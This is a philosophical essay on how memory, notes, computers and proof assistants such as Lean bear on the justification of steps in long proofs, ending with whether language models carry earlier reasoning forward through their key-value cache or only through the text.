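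Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced or sustained it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require memory to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that when true beliefs go in, true beliefs usually come out. Someone who memorized a book of falsehoods perfectly would have mostly false memories, but their memory would still be conditionally reliable. If a justified belief goes into a memory like this, the belief that comes out is justified too. Reliabilists therefore usually agree with Burge about which remembered beliefs are justified, but they think the reliability of memory helps to justify the belief, while Burge thinks it adds nothing to the force of its justification.

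One could also think of memory as a kind of testimony. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, describes a detective who works out from his clues that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later he reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. If the chief believes him, neither of them has the clues in mind. The chief is taking the detective's word for it, and the question is whether the detective is now just doing the same.

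Barnett uses the name "diary model" for the view that memory gives people evidence about what they used to think, which in turn is evidence about what is true. On this view, the mathematician on page 90 would be reasoning from the fact that she once accepted the lemma. Burge calls this a substantive use of memory, and it would make her warrant partly empirical. The model would also explain why Locke could not show that remembering a proof is better than hearing about one from a friend, since both would provide the same kind of evidence.

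Barnett rejects the diary model because memory and a diary play different psychological roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a further argument. Suppose the mathematician proved one lemma and accepted another after trying a few examples, and by page 90 she remembers both but has forgotten her reasons. On the diary model, the two are equally well supported, because all she has is a record of having accepted each. The model also implies that her reasons for a lemma change after she accepts it, even when she has learned and forgotten nothing relevant since. A diary that included how sure she was would help, but it would still only give her something to reason from, whereas a remembered lemma is normally something she already believes.

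### The verdicts on page 90

The accounts give these answers when asked whether the mathematician is justified in using her lemma:

| Account | What supports the lemma on page 90 | Sound proof | Fallacious proof | Forgotten doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservationism with the no-gain rule | The argument on page 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Evidentialism | Her seeming to remember the lemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
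| Conservatism | Her already believing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliabilism | A justified start and a conditionally reliable memory | Yes | No | No |
| Lackey's generativism | The argument on page 3, or her knowledge that she is careful | Yes | Yes, if she knows she is careful | Yes |
| Diary model | Her past judgement and her record of judging well | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reliabilist answers are less secure than they look. In later work summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frise argues that if memory reliably rebuilds beliefs, then by reliabilist standards the rebuilding can justify a belief that started out unjustified. Reliabilists may then have to count the belief as justified in the fallacious version as well.

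On all the accounts, the mathematician may use the lemma if the proof was sound, but the accounts may differ on how strongly she should believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by Laurence BonJour and Thomas Kelly that someone who forgets very strong evidence should end up with at least somewhat less justification. This fits the mathematician's case, because with the remainders in view she could rule out a mistake that she can no longer rule out on page 90. A preservationist who claims only that some justification survives, as Goldman does, can accept the objection. But Burge says that the warrant is unchanged, so he has to treat the extra risk as a reason for caution that lies outside the warrant.

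Kelly uses the fallacious version to argue for taking the past into account. Two people can finish a long piece of reasoning in the same state of mind even though one made a serious mistake on the way. They are plausibly not equally justified in their conclusions, but an evidentialist who looks only at the present moment has to say that they are.

Kelly's example supports the opposite conclusion from McGrath's, perhaps because the two beliefs are used differently. Nobody has offered the belief about Hannibal as part of a demonstration, so the only question is whether to keep it. The lemma on page 3 is part of the argument for the theorem. If it rests on a fallacy, the proof has a gap, even if the mathematician was sensible to trust her memory when she reached page 90. A referee would send the proof back for that gap without needing to know what she remembered.

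## Proofs too long for one mind to survey

People who work on long proofs nearly always write them down, so they can turn back to earlier pages, and some proofs have never been held in full in one person's mind. In 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple proved that four colours are enough for any map with up to 40 countries. Their argument had so many special cases that they could not publish it in full, and according to Wilson's history of the problem they left the details in a library at Yale. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to about 15,000 pages, and even a planned shorter version would fill about 3,000 very dense pages. *Last Person Standing* (2009) reports the mathematician Alexandre Borovik's fear that parts of mathematics like this are becoming too complicated for people.

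A language model also works from a written record, so the fair comparison is with a person who has notes.

### Rereading one's notes

Burge thinks memory can play a purely preservative role in a proof, in which case it "constitutes no element in a justification" (quoted in Malmgren, *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*). Whether notes can play the same role depends on how the mathematician uses them.

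If she rereads the argument about remainders and follows it, she proves the lemma again. The page helps her think of the argument, much as a diagram might, and her warrant is a priori. If she only glances at the lemma and then remembers it, the page has prompted her memory, which can preserve the warrant as before.

But suppose she has forgotten the lemma completely and finds a note: "Lemma 2, proved: the sum of two odd squares is never a square." If someone asks why she believes it, she can only answer that she proved it last month and wrote it down. She would lose that reason to believe it if the note turned out to be in someone else's handwriting, or if she also wrote "proved" next to results she meant to prove later.

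A defender of Burge could say that a prover who reads a lemma in her own notes is entitled to accept it without first arguing that the notes are reliable. That may be right, but it does not make her warrant a priori. She believes the lemma partly because she sees it written on the page. Burge gave up the claim that a listener can know a theorem a priori on a mathematician's word, and relying on a note is very similar.

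A record of results alone can also mislead an expert. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if one arrangement of countries had a certain technical property. Heinrich Heesch recognised the arrangement from his own list of arrangements with that property. Shimamoto asked for a new check anyway, and after 26 hours a computer found that the arrangement did not have the property. Rereading Heesch's list could not have revealed the mistake, because the list left out the calculations.

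### What makes a proof surveyable

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable, or perspicuous. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) quotes his remark that only "a structure whose reproduction is an easy task" is called a proof. He thought people must be able to tell with certainty whether two copies are the same proof, even if the handwriting or colours differ. Felix Mühlhölzer adds that reproducing a proof, in Wittgenstein's sense, is like reproducing a picture.

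A calculation written in tally marks can be too long to survey. Anyone can copy the strokes for 7 + 5 = 12 and see that the copy is right. The strokes for 70,000 + 50,000 would cover many pages, and anyone copying them would have to count them and might miscount.

This standard is about copying, so a proof can meet it without fitting into anyone's memory. Other philosophers ask for more. O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes local surveyability, the ability to check every step, from global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A student can check each line of a proof without seeing why it works, and an expert may see how it works without having checked all its cases. Descartes wanted both when he ran through a chain of relations until he seemed to see the whole at once.

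### What the computer checked in the four-colour proof

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a method that goes back to Kempe. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It cannot contain a country with three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and restore the border. The three neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for the country they surround.

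An arrangement of countries is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. A list of arrangements is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. If every arrangement on an unavoidable list is reducible, no such smallest map exists, and the four-colour theorem is true. Kempe's list had four entries: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. His mistake was in the five-neighbour case, which Appel and Haken replaced with about 1,500 larger arrangements.

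To find an unavoidable list, they gave each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. It is enough to consider maps in which no more than three countries meet at a point, and there V countries have 3V − 6 borders between them. Each border counts once for the country on either side, so the total charge is:

6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12

Moving charge between countries does not change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with exactly five gives 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more.

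- A country with five neighbours starts at 1 and gives everything away unless it touches another country with five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of them have five neighbours each. Two of those six must then be next to each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and larger countries do even worse.

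So every such map contains either two five-neighbour countries side by side or a five-neighbour country beside a six-neighbour country. Neither arrangement is reducible, so this rule does not prove the theorem. Appel and Haken changed their actual rules about 500 times and analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand.

In their proof of the four-colour theorem, Appel and Haken left reducibility to the computer. For each arrangement, a program considered every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. Wilson gives 31 essentially different colourings for a ring of six countries and 199,291 for a ring of 14, the largest size in the proof. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers, and the final proof uses the results for 1,482 arrangements. The journal's referees checked the part done by hand using Appel and Haken's notes, and ran a different program to check the rest.

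### Did the computer make the theorem empirical?

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, is short enough for them to survey, and could in principle be written out in formal logic. The four-colour proof is convincing and could be formalized, but nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept those calculations because experience with machines and programs has led them to trust the computer. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition known a posteriori, that is, with a justification that depends on experience.

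Secco and Pereira object that he sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. In Bassler's terms, people cannot survey part of the proof locally, but they can survey the whole globally because they can understand what the program does and why that is enough.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller cannot follow it, and the same is true of a computer's. Teller is right about proofs, but people can have different warrants for believing the same theorem. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker said that calculation has always been partly empirical, because people who calculate by hand also have to believe that they made no slips. On their view, Tymoczko's only mistake was to think that the computer had introduced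 something new. Burge would deny that the belief that no slips were made has to be part of the warrant, for the same reason that he denies this about memory. Swart (1980) went further and argued that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them.

Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem only a posteriori, but he added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. His position seems the best of these because it separates the source of a warrant from its strength, as Burge does, and fits how people reacted at the time. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

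Burge's "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) extends his account of testimony to argue that people can gain a priori knowledge from computers. On that account, people may accept what an intelligible message presents as true unless they have a reason not to, because such messages normally come from a rational source or a resource for reason. A computer can be such a resource. A person has to see the printout, but seeing it only gives them access to the theorem, and their warrant for believing it need not include premises about the computer's circuits.

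His later change of mind about testimony makes this hard to maintain, since people depend on sight to read a printout just as they depend on hearing to understand a friend. But the claim about entitlement can still stand. People do not have to establish that a computer is reliable before they use it, any more than they do with paper or their own memory.

In the four-colour proof, Appel and Haken relied on the computer more as one relies on a colleague than on memory or paper. A mathematician's memory and notes give her back something she once worked out. No person had worked out the 1,482 reductions, so there was no earlier justification for the computer to preserve.

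### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Appel and Haken had not proved that their programs were correct. In 2000, Georges Gonthier set out to prove that part of the code from a later version of the proof was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do. To settle this, he formalized the whole theorem with a proof assistant, a program in which people write every definition and step in a language that a computer can check.

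*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof in Lean has to pass a small program called the kernel. In the proof that there are infinitely many primes, the kernel would check each inference in step 1 against fixed rules, then store the statement that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. When step 6 cites this statement, the kernel checks that N is a whole number greater than 1, without rechecking the argument about smallest divisors. It also keeps suppositions separate from results, so whatever depends on the list of primes in step 2 remains conditional on it.

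The kernel therefore reuses lemmas much as a person does, but it stores each lemma's exact statement, and only after accepting a proof of it. Nobody has to remember the proof or see it as a whole.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For some theorems, this check is a large job. The company Axiom has used AI to formalize the classification of the finite simple groups, and the relevant definitions alone take about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

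The kernel could also contain a mistake. Breitner reports that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

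### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The zeros of the zeta function are closely tied to how the primes are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of them have real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

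The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche, whose own proof of correctness assumes only set theory. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

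Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent kernel separately checked 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contained no hidden assumptions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that passed checks by six kernels.

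Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read the original and less than four weeks to read the short version. But reading the short version is not enough to check it, as Tymoczko's standard requires, because one line can make Lean work out many steps by itself and the proof relies on Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines.

Global surveyability came more slowly. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when the proof came out. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain the whole argument.

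### Whose warrant does a reader have?

A number theorist might accept the Riemann hypothesis after reading the communities' certification, because several checkers accepted the proof and the formal statement is the right one. These are excellent reasons, probably better than anyone has for trusting a ninety-page proof that a few referees have read. But they are about programs and the people who ran them, so she could not use them to explain why the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

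With ordinary testimony, she would be relying on the warrant of someone who understood the proof, but there may have been no such person. Although the kernel checked every step, it has no beliefs about the zeta function, so it seems odd to say that it has a warrant.

The proof's correctness doesn't show that Claude had the warrant for it, or that Claude kept hold of its reasons from the first lemma to the last. The kernel lets an author cite a lemma by name, so an author who had forgotten why the lemma was true could still finish the proof. The author might never have had a reason at all, since a program that tried steps at random and kept the ones Lean accepted would eventually prove that there are infinitely many primes.

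Lean would also have caught the fallacy on page 3 of the mathematician's proof when she first entered it, regardless of what she remembered by page 90. A checked proof establishes its conclusion even if nobody remembers the justification, so it is not evidence that anybody does. Claude could have written the same Lean files whether it still had the reasons for an early lemma available or was relying only on the lemma's name. To find out which, researchers would have to study the model while it was writing.

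## Two views of how a model relates to its earlier steps

A model that cites a lemma it proved 5,000 tokens ago might be like a mathematician who remembers the lemma, or like someone who has lost their memory and finds the lemma written down. Beckmann and Butlin give the best reasons for the comparison with remembering, and Levy and colleagues defend the comparison with memory loss. Nobody seems to have applied Burge's account of memory to language models. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses whether models make inferences, but it uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account rather than Burge's. We therefore have to work out from Burge's conditions themselves what they imply about the two comparisons.

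### The model as a person who remembers

Someone proving a theorem usually continues from the result of step 1 rather than assessing it as a report. A model may do the same, because each forward pass produces vectors that later passes can access through attention. At step 6, the model can therefore use both the words of step 1 and what it worked out while processing them.

Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". At "Jordan", the model combines the two names and retrieves the fact that he plays basketball. At "plays", it uses that fact to predict "basketball". The sport had not appeared in the text, so the model reached a result at one token and used it at the next without writing it down.

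Their other example comes from experiments on Claude by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. When asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, and it steered the words that followed. Beckmann and Butlin compare this representation to an intention because it came before the action, guided it and brought about what it represented.

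They call such links quasi-psychological connections. Of the candidates that other philosophers had proposed for the mind in a language model, they think the strongest is the model as it runs in a single conversation, which they call a virtual instance. On this view, a long proof would have one reasoner, whose earlier states directly shape its later ones. The same weights process the whole text, so the vectors from step 1 are already in a form the model can use at step 6.

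Both examples cover short distances, though, one a single token and the other a line of verse. Neither shows that a model can keep a lemma available for 5,000 tokens, or track whether it asserted the lemma or only supposed it.

### The model as a solver at a whiteboard

The person in Levy and colleagues' whiteboard story has no memory of earlier visits to the board, but can still solve a long problem. In each ten-second interval, they can do several calculations in their head and write only the last result. They always come back in the same state and will read the marks the same way, so they can use abbreviations or even a private code that an onlooker might completely misunderstand.

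Levy and colleagues conclude that the text is a state, which holds whatever the process needs to continue, rather than a log of what happened. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, "2 × 3 = 6 ; 5 +" is enough to reach the answer, whether the solver got the 6 by multiplying, adding 3 and 3, or guessing.

They also say that only the tokens last from one pass to the next. The stored vectors save time, but if an engineer deleted them all, the model would recompute them from the text and continue as before.

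This is their strongest point, and Beckmann and Butlin accept the facts behind it. They explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the vectors from the text, and the result is almost identical. The two papers therefore largely agree about how the model works, but disagree about whether something it could recompute counts as something it carries forward.

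One good reason to count the stored vectors from step 1 as memory is that they contain the results of work that the text alone does not, even though the text and the weights together determine them. Similarly, Euclid's axioms determine Pythagoras' theorem, but a person who has learnt the axioms does not yet know the theorem. In ordinary use, the model also doesn't reread the earlier text. It processes the newest token and uses the stored vectors for everything before it.

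The whiteboard story is also incomplete when the model does have to rebuild its vectors. Levy and colleagues say that the model recreates its internal states exactly. A solver who did this would return to the room and repeat, in order, every thought they had at each word on the board before adding another word. They would not remember the previous visit, but they would have far more information than an ordinary person with amnesia who reads the board once.

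### Birch and the succession of doctors

Levy and colleagues' solver is the same person on every visit, but the philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a chatbot has even this much continuity. He points out that a data centre in Vancouver might process one message, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the message after that. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that the only thing connecting the steps of a conversation is "a textual record of the conversation history". Keeling and Street (2026) quote this passage and reply to it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

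Birch compares this to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. No patient would accept a doctor's promise that they will now have the same doctor at every appointment because each successor will receive a full transcript. Birch allows that each running copy of a model might reconstruct beliefs and desires from the transcript. But he thinks these would differ too much from the earlier ones, because the model's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next.

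If Birch is right, a model cannot meet Burge's fifth condition, which requires the same reasoner to take a step and reuse it. Reusing an earlier step would be like one doctor writing a prescription on Friday based on a diagnosis another doctor made on Monday.

Keeling and Street reply that the doctors are a poor comparison. If the second doctor's mind worked exactly like the first's and held all the same memories, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous, and two running copies of one model are duplicates in this sense. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a doctor's state of mind depends on much besides the notes, such as whether they have had a coffee, while a model has only its text and its weights. To make the cases parallel, one would have to reset the doctor's brain to the same physical state and give them an identical history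 of experience.

The post also answers Birch's point about chance. Someone might list five things to do, give each a probability and let a random device choose. If it picks an unlikely option, such as a walk, the person who goes for the walk is still the person who wrote the list. Similarly, a mathematician can toss a coin to decide which case of a proof to do first without forgetting her lemmas.

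These replies work well if continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental states, as Derek Parfit thought. They help less with Burge's condition that reasoning needs an individual who really lasts from one step to the next. A duplicate of the mathematician would share her psychology but would not have proved her lemma. Knowles (2013), in *Perdurance and Personhood*, replies to Burge on behalf of philosophers who think that a person is a series of stages. If that reply succeeds, the fact that a model runs as a series of passes does not by itself rule out a single reasoner.

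Birch's argument is also weaker for a chain of thought than for a chat. The moves between data centres that he describes happen between messages, but a model normally writes a chain of thought within one response. Keeling and Street read him as denying continuity between different running copies of a model, not between successive passes of one copy. On that reading, his argument allows that one reasoner wrote both token 50 and token 5,000. They mention a stronger reading that would rule this out, but it assumes that only the text connects one pass with the next, which Beckmann and Butlin reject.

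Birch also relies on the fact that many models send different inputs to different specialised sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin explain that this makes little difference to continuity. The model chooses sub-networks separately for each token, but all tokens share the attention layers, and every sub-network works on the same vectors.

### Three people who need the same lemma

Three mathematicians have each proved that the sum of two odd squares is never a square, and each needs this lemma on page 90 of a long proof. Ruth remembers it, and Daniel looks it up in his notes. Vera has lost her memory since proving it, and finds it in a notebook that turns out to be hers.

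Daniel may prove the lemma again by following his argument about remainders, remember it when he sees the statement, or just accept the statement on the page.

Vera will not remember anything, but she can follow a written argument as well as Daniel can. If the notebook gives only the result, she has to take it on trust, much as she would if someone else had written it.

| What the person does | Uses a premise about the record? | Is the lemma marked as their own? | Source of the warrant |
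|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the lemma (Ruth, or Daniel once it comes back to him) | No | Yes | The original proof |
| Follows the written argument (Daniel or Vera) | No | It doesn't need to be | The proof, done again |
| Accepts the bare result (Daniel or Vera) | Usually: "the notes say so" | Only by the handwriting or the name on the cover | Partly the experience of reading |

On Burge's account, remembering a lemma differs in kind from accepting it from a notebook, because the reader's warrant depends partly on sight. Someone who rereads notes is always either remembering the lemma, proving it again or accepting the record, so rereading is not a separate kind, and amnesia matters only because it rules out remembering.

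Christensen and Kornblith doubt that the remaining difference is deep. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, they wonder how much relying on the premise that one's memory is reliable differs from simply relying on one's memory. They think the distinction describes what reasoning is like for the reasoner, but not the kind of justification that results. They are right that Ruth may be no better supported than Vera, whose notebook could be more accurate than Ruth's memory. But different things would undermine the two warrants. Evidence that somebody had forged the notebook would give Vera, but not Ruth, a reason to give up the lemma.

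If a model remembers as Beckmann and Butlin suggest, it resembles Ruth with page 3 still open on her desk. On the whiteboard view, it resembles Vera, except that she would have to lose her memory again after every word. If Vera could go through the notebook and have all her original thoughts again, she would be doing something much closer to proving the lemma again than to accepting a bare result.

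This affects Burge's argument that reasoning over time requires preservative memory. His reader could never finish a proof by acquiring each warrant again, because they would lose step 4 while re-proving step 1. A model that rebuilds its vectors has the results of both steps available at once. So a whiteboard solver of this kind might manage without preservative memory, even if no human could.

### Does the model need a premise about its own text?

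Burge's fourth condition is that a person reuses a step without a premise about the record. When the model uses the 6 in the tennis-ball problem, it doesn't first write that it got 6 earlier and that its earlier results are usually right, and if it is like Ruth, it needs no such premise.

It may not need one on the whiteboard view either. The solver has to trust the board, but trust can be a rule that a thinker follows rather than a premise, a point Matthen makes about memory. *How LLMs Might Think* describes a similar dispute about inference. Boghossian holds that a person who infers something must take their premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reply that people do this explicitly only in richer kinds of inference, and that in simpler kinds a rule built into the thinker's architecture can serve much of the same function. Training might similarly have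 built into a model's weights a rule to continue from what the text already contains. The fourth condition therefore does little to distinguish the two views.

Vera's warrant is partly empirical even if she trusts the notebook without relying on a premise, because she has to see what it says. Burge gave up his claim about a priori testimony for this kind of reason. But the system passes a model's own tokens to it as exact symbols, without the model looking at them, so there is no handwriting to misread. It is unclear whether this counts as perception. If it does not, Burge's reason for calling Vera's warrant empirical does not apply to the model.

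The words a model writes are poor evidence about the fourth condition. A model may write "as I showed above", but mathematicians who simply remember the result write this too. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code for something else.

### Whose step was it?

The fifth condition separates the views more clearly, but applying it requires deciding what the reasoner is. Treating the weights alone as the reasoner is too broad, because the same weights run in many conversations at once. A lemma that the model proved for one user would then count as its own step in a conversation where nobody had mentioned it.

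Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance avoids this problem but raises questions about interruptions. Suppose the system switches to a different model just after Claude has written "His hunger". The new model cannot use the old model's vectors, so it builds its own from the transcript, and it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. If the new model then used a lemma the old one had proved, it would be like a colleague taking over the notebook.

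In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to identify the speaker with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. That entity can survive the switch, so the lemma would still be its own. Keeling and Street also allow one mind to persist across several models. They suggest this mind belongs to a character that emerges between the user and the models, and they compare it to a glider in the Game of Life, a shape that moves across a grid whose squares stay fixed.

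Beckmann and Butlin leave open two interpretations of what happens when the same model moves to a new server and rebuilds its vectors. Either a new instance has reconstructed the old one's history, or a single instance has continued despite an interruption in its states. The question does not arise when a chain of thought runs without a break.

Even then, the connections Beckmann and Butlin describe are not enough to meet the fifth condition. They say that attention works the same way on text the model wrote and on text a user typed. If a user supplies step 1 and the model uses it at step 6, the steps are connected in the same way as if the model had proved step 1 itself. A person who was told step 1 would have a different warrant for it than if they had proved it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge requires memory to mark an earlier step as the reasoner's own, so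 a model would need some way to tell its own steps from other people's.

### What experiments could settle

Both sides accept that a model can rebuild its vectors from the text, so it would be more informative to test whether later passes use anything the text leaves out. For example, the text does not show how confident the model was when it first chose the 6, but some trace of that confidence might survive in the vectors and affect what the model does later. Researchers can test for this by changing the vectors while leaving the text alone. If the changes made no difference, the whiteboard would be a good picture of how a model works.

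Even if they did make a difference, it would still matter how far the effect reaches and what it includes. A plan for the end of a line of verse is much less than the reason for a lemma 5,000 tokens back, or the fact that the lemma depended on a supposition. It is also an open question whether a model that writes the 6 again retrieved its earlier result or multiplied 2 by 3 a second time.

To test the fifth condition, researchers could give a model the same proof twice, once with a step 1 that the model wrote and once with the same words inserted by someone else. They could then check whether the model uses step 1 differently at step 6.

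## What a model carries forward besides the text

As a model writes, it carries forward both the text and the key-value cache from one forward pass to the next. The cache stores vectors computed at earlier tokens. Levy and colleagues leave it off their whiteboard because the model could recompute it, and Jonathan Birch thinks only the transcript connects the steps of a conversation. Whether they are right depends on what the cache contains and how later passes use it.

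### How a later token uses earlier ones

Each token has a vector, and every layer adds to it. Most of this computation handles each token separately. Attention is the part of a layer that lets a later token use information from earlier ones.

Attention happens in several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the key, the value and the query. Beckmann and Butlin describe the key as an index of the information at that token and the value as the information itself. The head compares the query with the keys.

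At token t, the head first compares the token's query q with the key k(j) of every token j up to and including t. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the values v(j):

weight(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / [exp(q·k(1)/√d) + … + exp(q·k(t)/√d)]

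output = weight(1) × v(1) + … + weight(t) × v(t)

Suppose the text is "Michael Jordan", each name is one token, and the vectors have two entries. (In real models they often have 128.) Let the query at "Jordan" be (1, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | (2, 0) | 2/√2 = 1.41 | 0.80 | (10, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Jordan | (0, 1) | 0/√2 = 0 | 0.20 | (0, 10) | (0, 2) |

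The output is (8, 2), most of which comes from "Michael". The model multiplies this by another matrix and adds the result to the vector for "Jordan". That vector then contains information about both names, and later layers can use it to retrieve the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that when the third token arrives, an attention head needs the keys and values of the first two tokens again, but not their queries. Later tokens can't change those keys and values, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the system stores them instead of computing them again.

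### How much the cache holds

Beckmann and Butlin use a count to show how much richer this is than a transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000 links

and each link carries 128 numbers. The 8 are the heads that have their own keys and values. The model has more query heads than that, but they share keys and values in groups to save memory. By token 5,000 there are about 3.2 million links.

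The cache also takes up far more space than the text. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *BellowsKV*, calculate that a 131,000-token text gives Llama-3.1-8B a cache of 16.8 gigabytes, slightly more than the model itself. The tokens alone would fit in 300 kilobytes.

These figures overstate how much reaches the new token. In each layer, a head adds its weighted values together, so it produces 128 numbers whether there are 100 earlier tokens or 5,000. A token with a weight of 0.0001 contributes almost nothing. Even a large cache may contain only what the model could work out again from the text.

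### Deleting the cache

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested what happens without a cache. They asked six models, with 135 million to 4 billion weights, to explain why the sky is blue. Each model wrote 30 tokens, always choosing the most probable next one. It did this once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Each model's two outputs were identical, but working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

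One short prompt is a limited test, but the result is expected. The model computes the keys and values from the text and its fixed weights, so the same text should always give the same cache.

Qasim and colleagues' wider claim, that a single stored vector per token can replace the keys and values of every layer, is misleading as it stands, because their own equations compute each layer's keys from the vector that enters that layer. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) also rebuilds keys and values from stored vectors, but it stores one per token for each layer. Neighbouring layers can't simply share keys either. Zhang and Chen compared the directions of vectors in adjacent layers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vectors entering the layers scored as high as 0.87, but the keys computed from them scored close to 0, because each layer has its own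 matrices.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct this in *AnchorKV*, a later paper with three of the same authors. They explain that one vector per token is enough if it is the vector that enters the bottom layer and the model then runs the whole text through its layers again. When they skipped the rerun and used a stored vector directly for other layers, they got errors in all 34 tests. With the rerun, they recovered every key and value exactly in 12 models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

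In these models, the bottom layer's input vector is the token's entry in a fixed table, so storing the vector amounts to storing the token. The wider claim therefore reduces to the narrower one, that a model can rebuild its cache from the text.

The rebuilding has to account for each token's position. In one version of Google's Gemma 3, 29 of the 34 layers use only a recent stretch of text. A simpler method that ignored position cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 49.2 to 25.0 percent, the score expected from guessing. Li and colleagues solved the problem by also storing each token's position.

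### Traces of rounding

Rebuilding the cache gives exactly the same values only if the computer adds numbers in the same order, because it rounds as it goes. Suppose a computer calculates 1,000 + 4 + 4 and rounds to three significant digits after each addition. Working from left to right, it gets 1,000, since 1,004 rounds down both times. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

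Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that three models often produced different text with and without a cache when they used 16-bit numbers, which are common in practice. No token changed with more precise 32-bit numbers, so the lower precision clearly caused the differences. The size of the effect is unclear, because Chodavarapu and Xu report that every pair of 16-bit runs diverged but elsewhere put the rate of changed tokens at about 1 percent.

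The differences can be large enough to matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. When Li and colleagues had a model process the same text in different-sized pieces, its scores for candidate tokens changed by up to 1.25. If one candidate gains that much on another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 3.5.

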